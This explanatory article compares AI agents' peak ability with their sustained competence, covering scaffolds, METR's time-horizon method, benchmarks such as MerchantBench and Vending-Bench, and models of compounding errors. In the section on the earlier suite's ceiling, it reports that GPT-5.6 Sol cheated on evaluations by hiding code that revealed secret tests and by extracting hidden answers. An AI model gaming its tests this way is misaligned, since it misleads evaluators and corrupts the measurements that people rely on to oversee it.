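# Sustained competence versus peak ability in AI agents

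## Doing a step well and staying competent for weeks

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending email or ordering stock. An agent can do each step of a job well and still fail to keep doing the job well for weeks. Peak ability is the hardest task an agent can complete in a good attempt. Sustained competence is an agent's ability to keep working to an acceptable standard over a long, continuing stretch, including noticing and fixing its own mistakes. Most tests of AI measure something close to peak ability, but most jobs require sustained competence, so the relation between the two matters for forecasting which jobs AI will take over and for judging how much danger an unsupervised agent could pose.

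### What an agent consists of

Nearly every current agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that learned to predict the next word from a vast amount of text. A language model on its own produces text and stops. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain that it becomes an agent only when other software gives it at least tools for acting and a memory that carries information from one call of the model to the next. The agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model a text that sets out the goal and the situation. The model's reply names an action, such as a web search. The software performs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in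 a loop".

In the broad sense, a scaffold, also called a harness, is all the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the parts that exist before work starts, such as the instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the program that runs them. Gertler and colleagues argue that this division breaks down in practice, because the running program keeps reassembling those parts.

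Measured performance depends a good deal on the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another, though they caution that the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. Scaffolds also matter in longer work. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight models ran a simulated online shop for a year. On average, they ended with 53.3% more in net assets under a scaffold with built-in planning and memory than under a minimal one, although one model did slightly worse with the richer scaffold. Peak ability and sustained competence therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and a score reported without the scaffold is hard to interpret.

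A long job produces more text than fits in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Scaffolds work around this limit with methods such as compaction and note-taking. In compaction, the model summarizes its history when the window is nearly full, and the agent continues from the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes to files outside the window and reads them back later. Both can lose information. Anthropic's engineers warn that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance emerges only later. A large window doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model recalls material less accurately as its window fills, an effect engineers call context rot.

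A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task or simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a business simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine, a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually takes 5 to 10 hours of real time. Because a model's output is partly random, two runs by the same agent can end very differently, so researchers repeat runs to see how much the results vary.

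### Fixing a fault and running a shop

An agent's best work can be well above its usual work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 hard engineering tasks, with eight runs per model on each task. On a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of the best that current technology can achieve, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% across all runs and 68.3% when only its best run on each task was counted. The higher figure is closer to peak ability, but a customer who orders the work once should expect a result nearer the lower one. To get the best of eight runs, the customer would have to identify it, and Cole and colleagues found that an agent choosing by its own test scores kept only about half of the gain.

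Even the lower figure does not measure sustained competence, because every run starts afresh and ends within 18 hours. Two ordinary occupations illustrate the difference. A contractor comes to fix a boiler that will not light. If it still does not light when she leaves, the customer calls somebody else, and the failure does not carry over to her next job. Her work is a bounded task, meaning a self-contained piece of work with a clear end and a test of success.

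A manager who runs a shop for a year reorders stock, sets prices, pays bills and answers suppliers. Probably none of this is as hard as diagnosing the boiler, but it is an ongoing role, with no natural end. New work arrives every morning, and past decisions affect later ones. For example, money he spent on umbrellas in a dry spring is not available for ice cream in July. He will certainly make mistakes, and a good part of his competence lies in how soon he catches them. If he wrongly believes that a delivery has arrived, the shelves stay empty until he checks.

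Length alone does not separate bounded tasks from ongoing roles. The engineering tasks of Cole and colleagues allow 4 to 18 hours and consume hundreds of millions of tokens, but they are still bounded, because each ends with a submission that a hidden test grades. Like ongoing roles, they have no pass mark, so the agent has to judge when its work is good enough. The simulated shop of Shi and colleagues is much closer to an ongoing role. An order uses up cash immediately, while refunds and bad reviews come later, so the agent must connect a complaint with a decision it made long before.

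Builders of such simulations usually call the ability to stay aligned with a goal and with past facts over hundreds or thousands of steps long-term coherence. Shi and colleagues divide it into operational coherence, which is continuing to act and to follow up on earlier decisions, and strategic coherence, which is continuing to serve the objective and revising the plan as evidence comes in. Sustained competence also requires good enough results. An agent that runs a shop for a year on a consistent but mediocre plan could count as coherent and still disappoint the owner.

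### Where the distinction came from

In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson, of the company Andon Labs, wrote that language models had reached PhD level in many academic fields and outperformed most professional programmers in competitions. Yet the "digital co-workers" one might have expected to do most of society's remote work had not appeared. The two reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that the missing piece was long-term coherence.

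In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a May 2024 conversation, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models might already match the smartest humans token by token, but were less useful because five minutes later they would no longer be writing code that fitted the project's broader goals. Schulman was more guarded, replying that better long-horizon performance "might go quite far" but that he did not expect it to unlock everything. He said models also struggled to think hard and to pay attention to what people asked of them, and human experts might bring taste or handle ambiguity better. He attributed part of the weakness to training, which at that time consisted mostly of single steps. He thought that training on longer projects would bring large gains, and that stronger models would need only a few examples to learn to recover from an error.

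The other source was METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do autonomously. Backlund and Petersson cite its 2024 finding that language models gained far less than humans from a larger time budget. METR had used very complex AI research tasks, so it was unclear whether the models had lost track of what they were doing or the problems were simply too hard for them. Backlund and Petersson chose work in which every step is easy, so that a failure would be more likely to reflect the length of the job. Every model they tested went badly off course in some runs.

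By 2025 the distinction was familiar enough for researchers to use it to summarize the field. In an interview with Patel (2025), the AI researcher Sholto Douglas distinguished a task's intellectual complexity from how long it takes. He argued that models had proved able to reach the peaks along many dimensions of complexity, but that long-running work as agents had not yet been demonstrated.

Cole and colleagues ran six models at time limits from 1/128 of the full allowance up to all of it, and every model scored higher with more time. A strong reading of METR's 2024 result, that extra hours don't help a language model, therefore no longer holds for engineering work that lasts most of a day. Cole and colleagues warn that their scores are not percentages of human capability, so their experiment does not repeat METR's comparison or show whether models gain as much from extra time as people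 do.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who draw this distinction tend to conflate three claims. The measurement claim is that peak ability and sustained competence are different quantities, so measuring one does not determine the other. The divergence claim is that existing systems show a gap between the two. The persistence claim is that this gap will remain as models improve. A person can consistently accept the measurement claim and reject the persistence claim, but a sceptic who expects AI not to take over whole jobs for decades needs all three.

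The measurement claim is trivially true by definition, just as a runner's top speed and marathon time are different numbers. It matters in practice only if one number is a poor guide to the other. Evidence for that would be agents changing rank as the work gets longer. If a short test ranked agents exactly as a long one did, and predicted how well each would do, the long test would be unnecessary.

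Duration evidently affects models differently, and their rankings can change with it. In the experiment with time limits, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at short limits, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at the full limit. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that AI systems run on, compared long efforts with short ones under equal budgets of computing time. GPT-6 Astra did better with long efforts on all six tasks, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short ones on three. Both benchmarks consist of bounded tasks, so they support the measurement claim over hours but don't test it over weeks. The different scores also don't establish two different abilities, since a single underlying skill could drive both.

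The ideal test of the divergence claim would take an agent that handles the parts of a job competently in isolation, have it do the whole job for a long time, and compare its performance with that of people doing the same work. The comparison is essential because people also perform worse on an ordinary day than on their best one, so the notable result would be an agent whose performance drops more than a person's. The claim would weaken if people deteriorated just as much, or if agents failed in long runs only at steps they could not do in short ones.

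Shi and colleagues come fairly close to this test. Their best combination of model and scaffold finished the simulated year with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. There were only three human participants, and none had experience running an online shop. The shortfall alone does not prove much, because an agent that chose poor products from the first day would also finish far behind. What the agents did over the year is better evidence. In one run, the agent gave up on its store on day 104, although it could still have taken useful actions, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could have acted.

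Agents also give up early outside simulated shops. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents pursued research projects over several days. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. One of the agents tried six approaches, ruled them all out within fourteen hours, and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours. A lack of skill at individual steps does not easily explain why an agent would stop with time and money left. The researchers suspect that the models misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour because they learned from human data. Two case studies cannot show how common the problem is. Some failures on long jobs also need no special explanation, because an agent with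 a small, constant chance of error at each step will fail at most long jobs.

The claim that the gap will persist is a forecast, and results from one generation of models cannot establish it. Supporting it would require either several generations in which peak ability rose and sustained competence lagged behind, or evidence that the gap has a cause better models would not remove. The claim also needs to be stated more clearly than it usually is. If the period over which an agent stays competent grew from a day to a year while its peak ability grew just as fast, a gap would remain in some sense, but the shop's owner would no longer care about it.

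Anthropic's guide offers a possible lasting cause. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, each token can attend to every other, so the number of pairs to track grows with the square of the text's length. Training data also contains fewer long sequences than short ones. The engineers infer that context will remain a limited resource and that staying coherent over long interactions will remain a central challenge. Their argument concerns memory, which is probably not the whole explanation, because Backlund and Petersson found little relation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped.

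Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also gives evidence on the other side. It describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. The engineers changed the scaffold to compensate, but the assumption behind that change no longer held when they moved to a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. This is one defect in one family of models, but it fits Schulman's expectation in 2024 that better models and training on longer projects would fix much of the weakness. It also makes any list of agents' long-run failings a poor basis for predicting those of the next generation.

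## What a time horizon measures, and how a job differs from a task

The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. The human hours are a unit of difficulty. The time horizon measures something close to peak ability on bounded tasks, though people often quote it as if it measured sustained competence.

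### From timed humans to a fitted curve

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, explains the method. The January 2026 version of the test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a long task from the original suite, in which the agent must write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without recording any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the average human time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

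To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more. A later analysis by METR suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

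Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. This matters more for the level of the horizons than for their growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but horizons would still grow at the same rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the percentage error increased with the length of the task, which is a real possibility when most of the longest times are estimates.

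METR next places the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent on each task in the main suite several times, usually six or eight. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff checks to look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

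Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR chooses the h and b that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the task length that corresponds to any success rate:

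t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.8. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and the exponent 1/b is 1.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1.25 gives about 0.177, and multiplying by 16 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 2.8 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. On the same curve, the agent succeeds at about 90% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks. If the slope were 1.6, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 6.7 hours. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in reliability.

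An agent with a 50% success rate at some task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR looked at tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range around the 50% horizon it gave for GPT-5 at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again does not help a customer whose job is one it always fails.

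The fitted curve can also hide a model's actual results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours. It had failed everything between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. METR found that better results can even lower the 50% horizon. When its analyst treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, because passing all the easy tasks lets the fitted curve fall more steeply.

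METR also tried other curves. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One alternative, a survival curve, treats failure as an event that can happen during the work, so it is relevant to whether the risk of failure rises or falls as the work goes on.

### What the number does not measure

METR's page of estimates also corrects the common misreading that a time horizon is how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon, since an agent can work for days without making progress, as one did in the research case studies.

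The human hours also differ from an ordinary employee's hours. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An employee who already knows the code, the customers and the reasons for past decisions would often finish much sooner, so eight hours on METR's scale may be far less than a day of that employee's work.

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are also self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and therefore rejects the inference that a model with an eight-hour horizon can automate all jobs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likewise tells a general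 audience that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI systems can displace.

METR's answer about repetition matters most for sustained competence. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row would be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. It wants a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, whereas the 1,000 problems could go to 1,000 people or copies of a model at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

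This rule makes sense for measuring difficulty, because without it anyone could create a long task by stringing easy ones together. An employer who can run many copies of an agent at once also has little need for one copy that can keep solving problems for 1,000 hours. But the rule excludes a large part of what employers pay people to do. A shop manager checks the stock every morning, pays invoices as they arrive and answers much the same complaint forty times a month. Each task takes a few minutes, so if the tasks are independent, a year of them counts as a few minutes of difficulty. The time horizon does not depend on whether the agent checks the stock as carefully on the 300th morning as on the first.

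A time horizon also does not depend on how the agent handles its own errors. An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks would get about 100 of the 1,000 maths problems wrong. Its horizon would be the same whether it marked those 100 answers as doubtful or submitted them with complete confidence. An employer would care a great deal about the difference.

Some small decisions depend on earlier ones, however. A shop manager's past orders affect his later ones, so an owner could not give each day to a different agent without passing on what the others had done. Running a shop might therefore qualify as a truly long task under METR's definition. But METR's suite contained no such task, and in March 2026 it had none longer than 30 hours. The definition excludes independent repetition, while linked work over months is missing because nobody has put it in the suite.

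### What a role has that a task lacks

METR's original paper acknowledges several systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. The tasks involve no other autonomous agents, few require the efficient use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that tasks in real workplaces connect to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

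The table sets six features of an ongoing role against METR's earlier suite and other tests of agents.

| Feature of an ongoing role | METR's suite before November 2026 | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No end point | Each run ends with a result or at a time or token limit | Cole and colleagues varied the time allowed, up to 18 hours; the shop of Shi and colleagues runs for a simulated year, then stops |
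| Inherited state | Self-contained tasks, with no history to know | In the simulated shop, the agent lives with its own earlier orders |
| Delayed feedback | One score at the end | In the simulated shop, refunds and bad reviews arrive well after the order that caused them |
| Interruptions | No other agents, and instructions that are complete from the start | The simulated shop produces new events, but the comparison of models and scaffolds does not isolate their effect |
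| Competing goals | One success criterion | The simulated shop has many pressures, but net assets serve as the common yardstick |
| Unclear success | Automatic pass or fail | Cole and colleagues set no pass mark, but a hidden test still grades the work |

Cole and colleagues changed only the time allowed, so they could attribute a change in score to it. The simulated shop combines inherited state with delayed feedback, so researchers cannot tell which of them caused a bad year. Separating their effects would require paired runs of the same shop, for example with refunds arriving the next day in one run and the next month in the other. Without such experiments, researchers can observe that agents do poorly in something like a role, but they cannot say which features of the role are responsible.

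A large part of a shop manager's job is noticing that a task needs doing, deciding which task comes first, and connecting a complaint in July with an order in April. In METR's tasks, the written instructions already cover most of this. An agent might do the rest of the job, such as ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers, as bounded tasks, with the scaffold keeping the records. If a job were only a bundle of such tasks, the time horizon would describe jobs much better than the table suggests. That view has some support, because built-in planning and memory improved the average result in the simulated shop, but somebody or something still has to identify, order and connect the tasks.

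### The ceiling of the earlier suite

In METR's January 2026 table, since corrected, the 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every 89 days counting only models released since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

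By then, the suite had few tasks that the best models failed, and METR needs some failures to measure a model well. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its 50% horizon came out at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. When METR excluded the tasks whose descriptions and solutions were public, about 15% of the suite, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to improve a result as far as it can.

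METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A horizon above that level from the earlier suite shows that a model was strong, but not how strong.

METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

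Suppose an agent makes ten runs at tasks of a certain length, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three successes by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. The same runs could therefore put the 50% horizon above or below that length, depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. None of the three rates is the single correct one. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the work as asked, whereas estimating what it could do if it stopped cheating requires guessing how the cheating runs would otherwise have ended.

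### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded,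 so "about a week" is a rough estimate.

In the update, METR also tested models' judgment by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him. One likely reason for the gap is training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

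These tests cover the last row of the table, unclear success. They don't test sustained competence, because designing an evaluation is a bounded task. A model could fail at it in an afternoon for lack of judgment, without ever losing track of a long job. The new results suggest a second obstacle to doing whole jobs, separate from long-term coherence. Data from real work give some support for this caution about whole jobs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data, including those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), show much shorter horizons than METR's chart.

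METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and it gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses that its estimate of human spending is very uncertain, and one contest cannot represent research in general. Still, this type of measure can show an agent running out of useful ideas as its budget grows, which a single pass or fail result would not show.

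### Why a higher success rate takes longer to reach

Most employers want a success rate well above 50%. METR has not published 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR has replied to critics that the trends for 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly.

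If METR is right and the slope b stays the same from one generation of models to the next, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. In the example with a slope of 0.8, the 80% horizon is 2.5 doublings behind. With a doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, models would reach 16 hours at 80% nine or ten months after reaching it at 50%. The 99% horizon in that example is about three minutes, and models would need about two and a half years to bring it up to 16 hours. On this view, models eventually reach high reliability at any given task length, but well after they reach 50%.

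METR's analysis gives some support to a constant slope. Of the several curves it tested on held-out results, the one with a single slope for all models predicted them best. Extrapolating to 99% is much less reliable, because the formula implies that a model almost never fails at a very short task, and real models occasionally do. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% on even the easiest tasks. If such a cap persisted, the 99% horizon would be shorter than the formula gives, and a model would have no 99.9% horizon.

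## How small errors add up, and how recovery offsets them

Success rates fall on longer tasks partly because of simple multiplication. Suppose a job has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step job in 0.7% of attempts. At 99.9% per step it succeeds in 61% of attempts, and at 99.99% in 95%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these three agents.

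Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. When step accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so cutting errors from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25% doubles it twice, while step accuracy rises by only half a point and then a quarter of a point. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that METR's time horizons can grow rapidly even as gains on short tests shrink.

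The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Dropping the independence assumption alone can change the result greatly. Suppose an agent averages 99% accuracy per step, but all its errors fall in one run out of ten, in which it gets 10% of steps wrong. It would complete about 90% of 500-step jobs, compared with the 0.7% the formula predicts. If an agent starts at 99% per step but its error rate rises during the job, even before its first mistake, it will do worse than the formula predicts.

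### When an agent can get back on course

Real agents also repair mistakes. If its program crashes, an agent can read the error message, change the code and run it again. A better model of such work has two states, on course and off course. At each step, an agent that is on course goes off course with probability e, its error rate. An agent that is off course gets back with probability r, its recovery rate. Engineers use the same model for machines that break down and need repair.

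In the long run, an agent goes off course as often as it gets back. If S is the share of steps it spends on course, then S × e = (1 − S) × r, which gives

S = r / (r + e)

The table compares two invented agents. Agent A makes ten times as many errors as agent B, but recovers much faster.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Recovery rate per step | 20% | 1% |
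| Chance of 10 steps without an error | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of 500 steps without an error | 0.7% | 61% |
| Average steps before an error | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average steps to recover | 5 | 100 |
| Long-run share of steps on course | 95% | 91% |

Agent B does better than agent A on tests of any length that end at the first error. But agent A is on course more of the time over a long stretch of work, because agent B takes twenty times as long to recover from an error. If both start on course, agent B is more likely to be on course at any given step until about step 67, and agent A is more likely after that.

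Which agent is better depends on the consequences of an error. An owner who needs the stock records to be right on most days should prefer agent A, whereas a bank that cannot recall a wrong payment should prefer agent B. Many jobs involve both reversible and irreversible errors. If one in a hundred of agent A's errors is irreversible, it has about a 95% chance of completing 500 steps without an irreversible error. The p^n formula still applies to irreversible errors, and the two-state model applies to the rest.

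The two-state model also simplifies by treating all errors as equally serious and assuming that an agent is as likely to recover on the hundredth step off course as on the first. But a shop manager who has ordered too much stock for three months has less cash left to fix the problem. The model is still useful because it separates the chance of going off course from the chance of recovering, which a single success rate combines. Sustained competence depends on both, so a test that only counts errors can rank agents wrongly for an ongoing role.

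### Making simple work longer

Testing whether task length itself causes failure requires steps that stay equally easy as the task grows. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer without writing out any reasoning.

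All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, but they lost accuracy when they had to carry a total from one turn to the next.

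Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the work went on, either because the text was growing longer or because of the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even for these models. The researchers call this effect, in which a model's past mistakes make further ones more likely, self-conditioning. They found a partial remedy in "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were right or wrong.

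Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single reply. Without it, no model that Sinha and colleagues tested could correctly add more than six numbers at once at least 80% of the time. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 steps.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 strings of growing length, without tools such as a calculator. The tasks were to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Not every model did every task, and the study produced 19 curves of accuracy against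 length. An answer counted as correct only if the whole string was right.

The p^n formula failed on all 19 curves. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short strings and then collapsed. The length at which half the answers were wrong ranged from 7 to 344 symbols, depending on the model and the task. All the models can take in far longer texts, so they had not run out of room. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

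accuracy = exp(−β × N × α^(N−1))

Here N is the string's length, β is the error rate at the start, and α measures how much each extra symbol raises the error rate for the whole string. If α is 1, errors don't build up and accuracy falls as in the p^n model. If β is 0.1% and α is 1.02, which is within the range found in the experiment, accuracy is about 88% at 50 symbols, 49% at 100 and practically zero at 200. With α at 1, it would still be 82% at 200. Several other curves with a sharp drop fit the data about as well, so the experiment establishes that accuracy collapses, but not that it follows this formula.

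The same study suggests that errors are not independent, because the model did much better when a string was split and it was given each piece separately. If errors were independent, splitting would not help, since the model would still have to get the same number of symbols right. On the quantum-mechanics task, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50% accuracy at about 80 symbols when it did the whole string at once, at 136 when the string was in two pieces and at 155 when it was in three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when combining the pieces. Even when all its pieces were correct, it combined two of them correctly only 82% of the time, and three 76% of the time.

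Repetition can also make a model lose its place. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly but failed on long runs of a single character. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Each step was easy, but nothing in the text marked how far the model had got.

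### Which part of the work fails

A score for a whole task does not show which part went wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts separately in a simulated ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B, a small model running without thinking, had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its history. Serval ran the test 20 times on each of two computers.

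The counter never failed in 8,000 steps on either computer. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Late in the run, the model was no worse at spotting recent duplicates, but it missed repeats of codes from 150 or more steps earlier and began to report new codes as duplicates. The task had become harder because there was more to remember.

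Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on both computers, but copying and adding were affected little or not at all. Text meant to help also caused errors. A list of the codes already seen reduced the errors on duplicates but broke the counter in all 20 runs, and repeating the rules before every record led to an error on duplicates within 25 steps in every run. Since many scaffolds add notes and retrieved documents to a model's text, these results suggest that builders should check what else such additions disrupt. However, the results come from one small model family and an artificial task in French, and Serval warns that thinking might change them.

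Success also drops sharply as tasks get longer when the tasks are closer to real agent work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by agents on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, using variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as checking file permissions, or by combining several independent tasks into one. As tasks grew, success held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening for web agents, and later for agents working on operating systems and databases.

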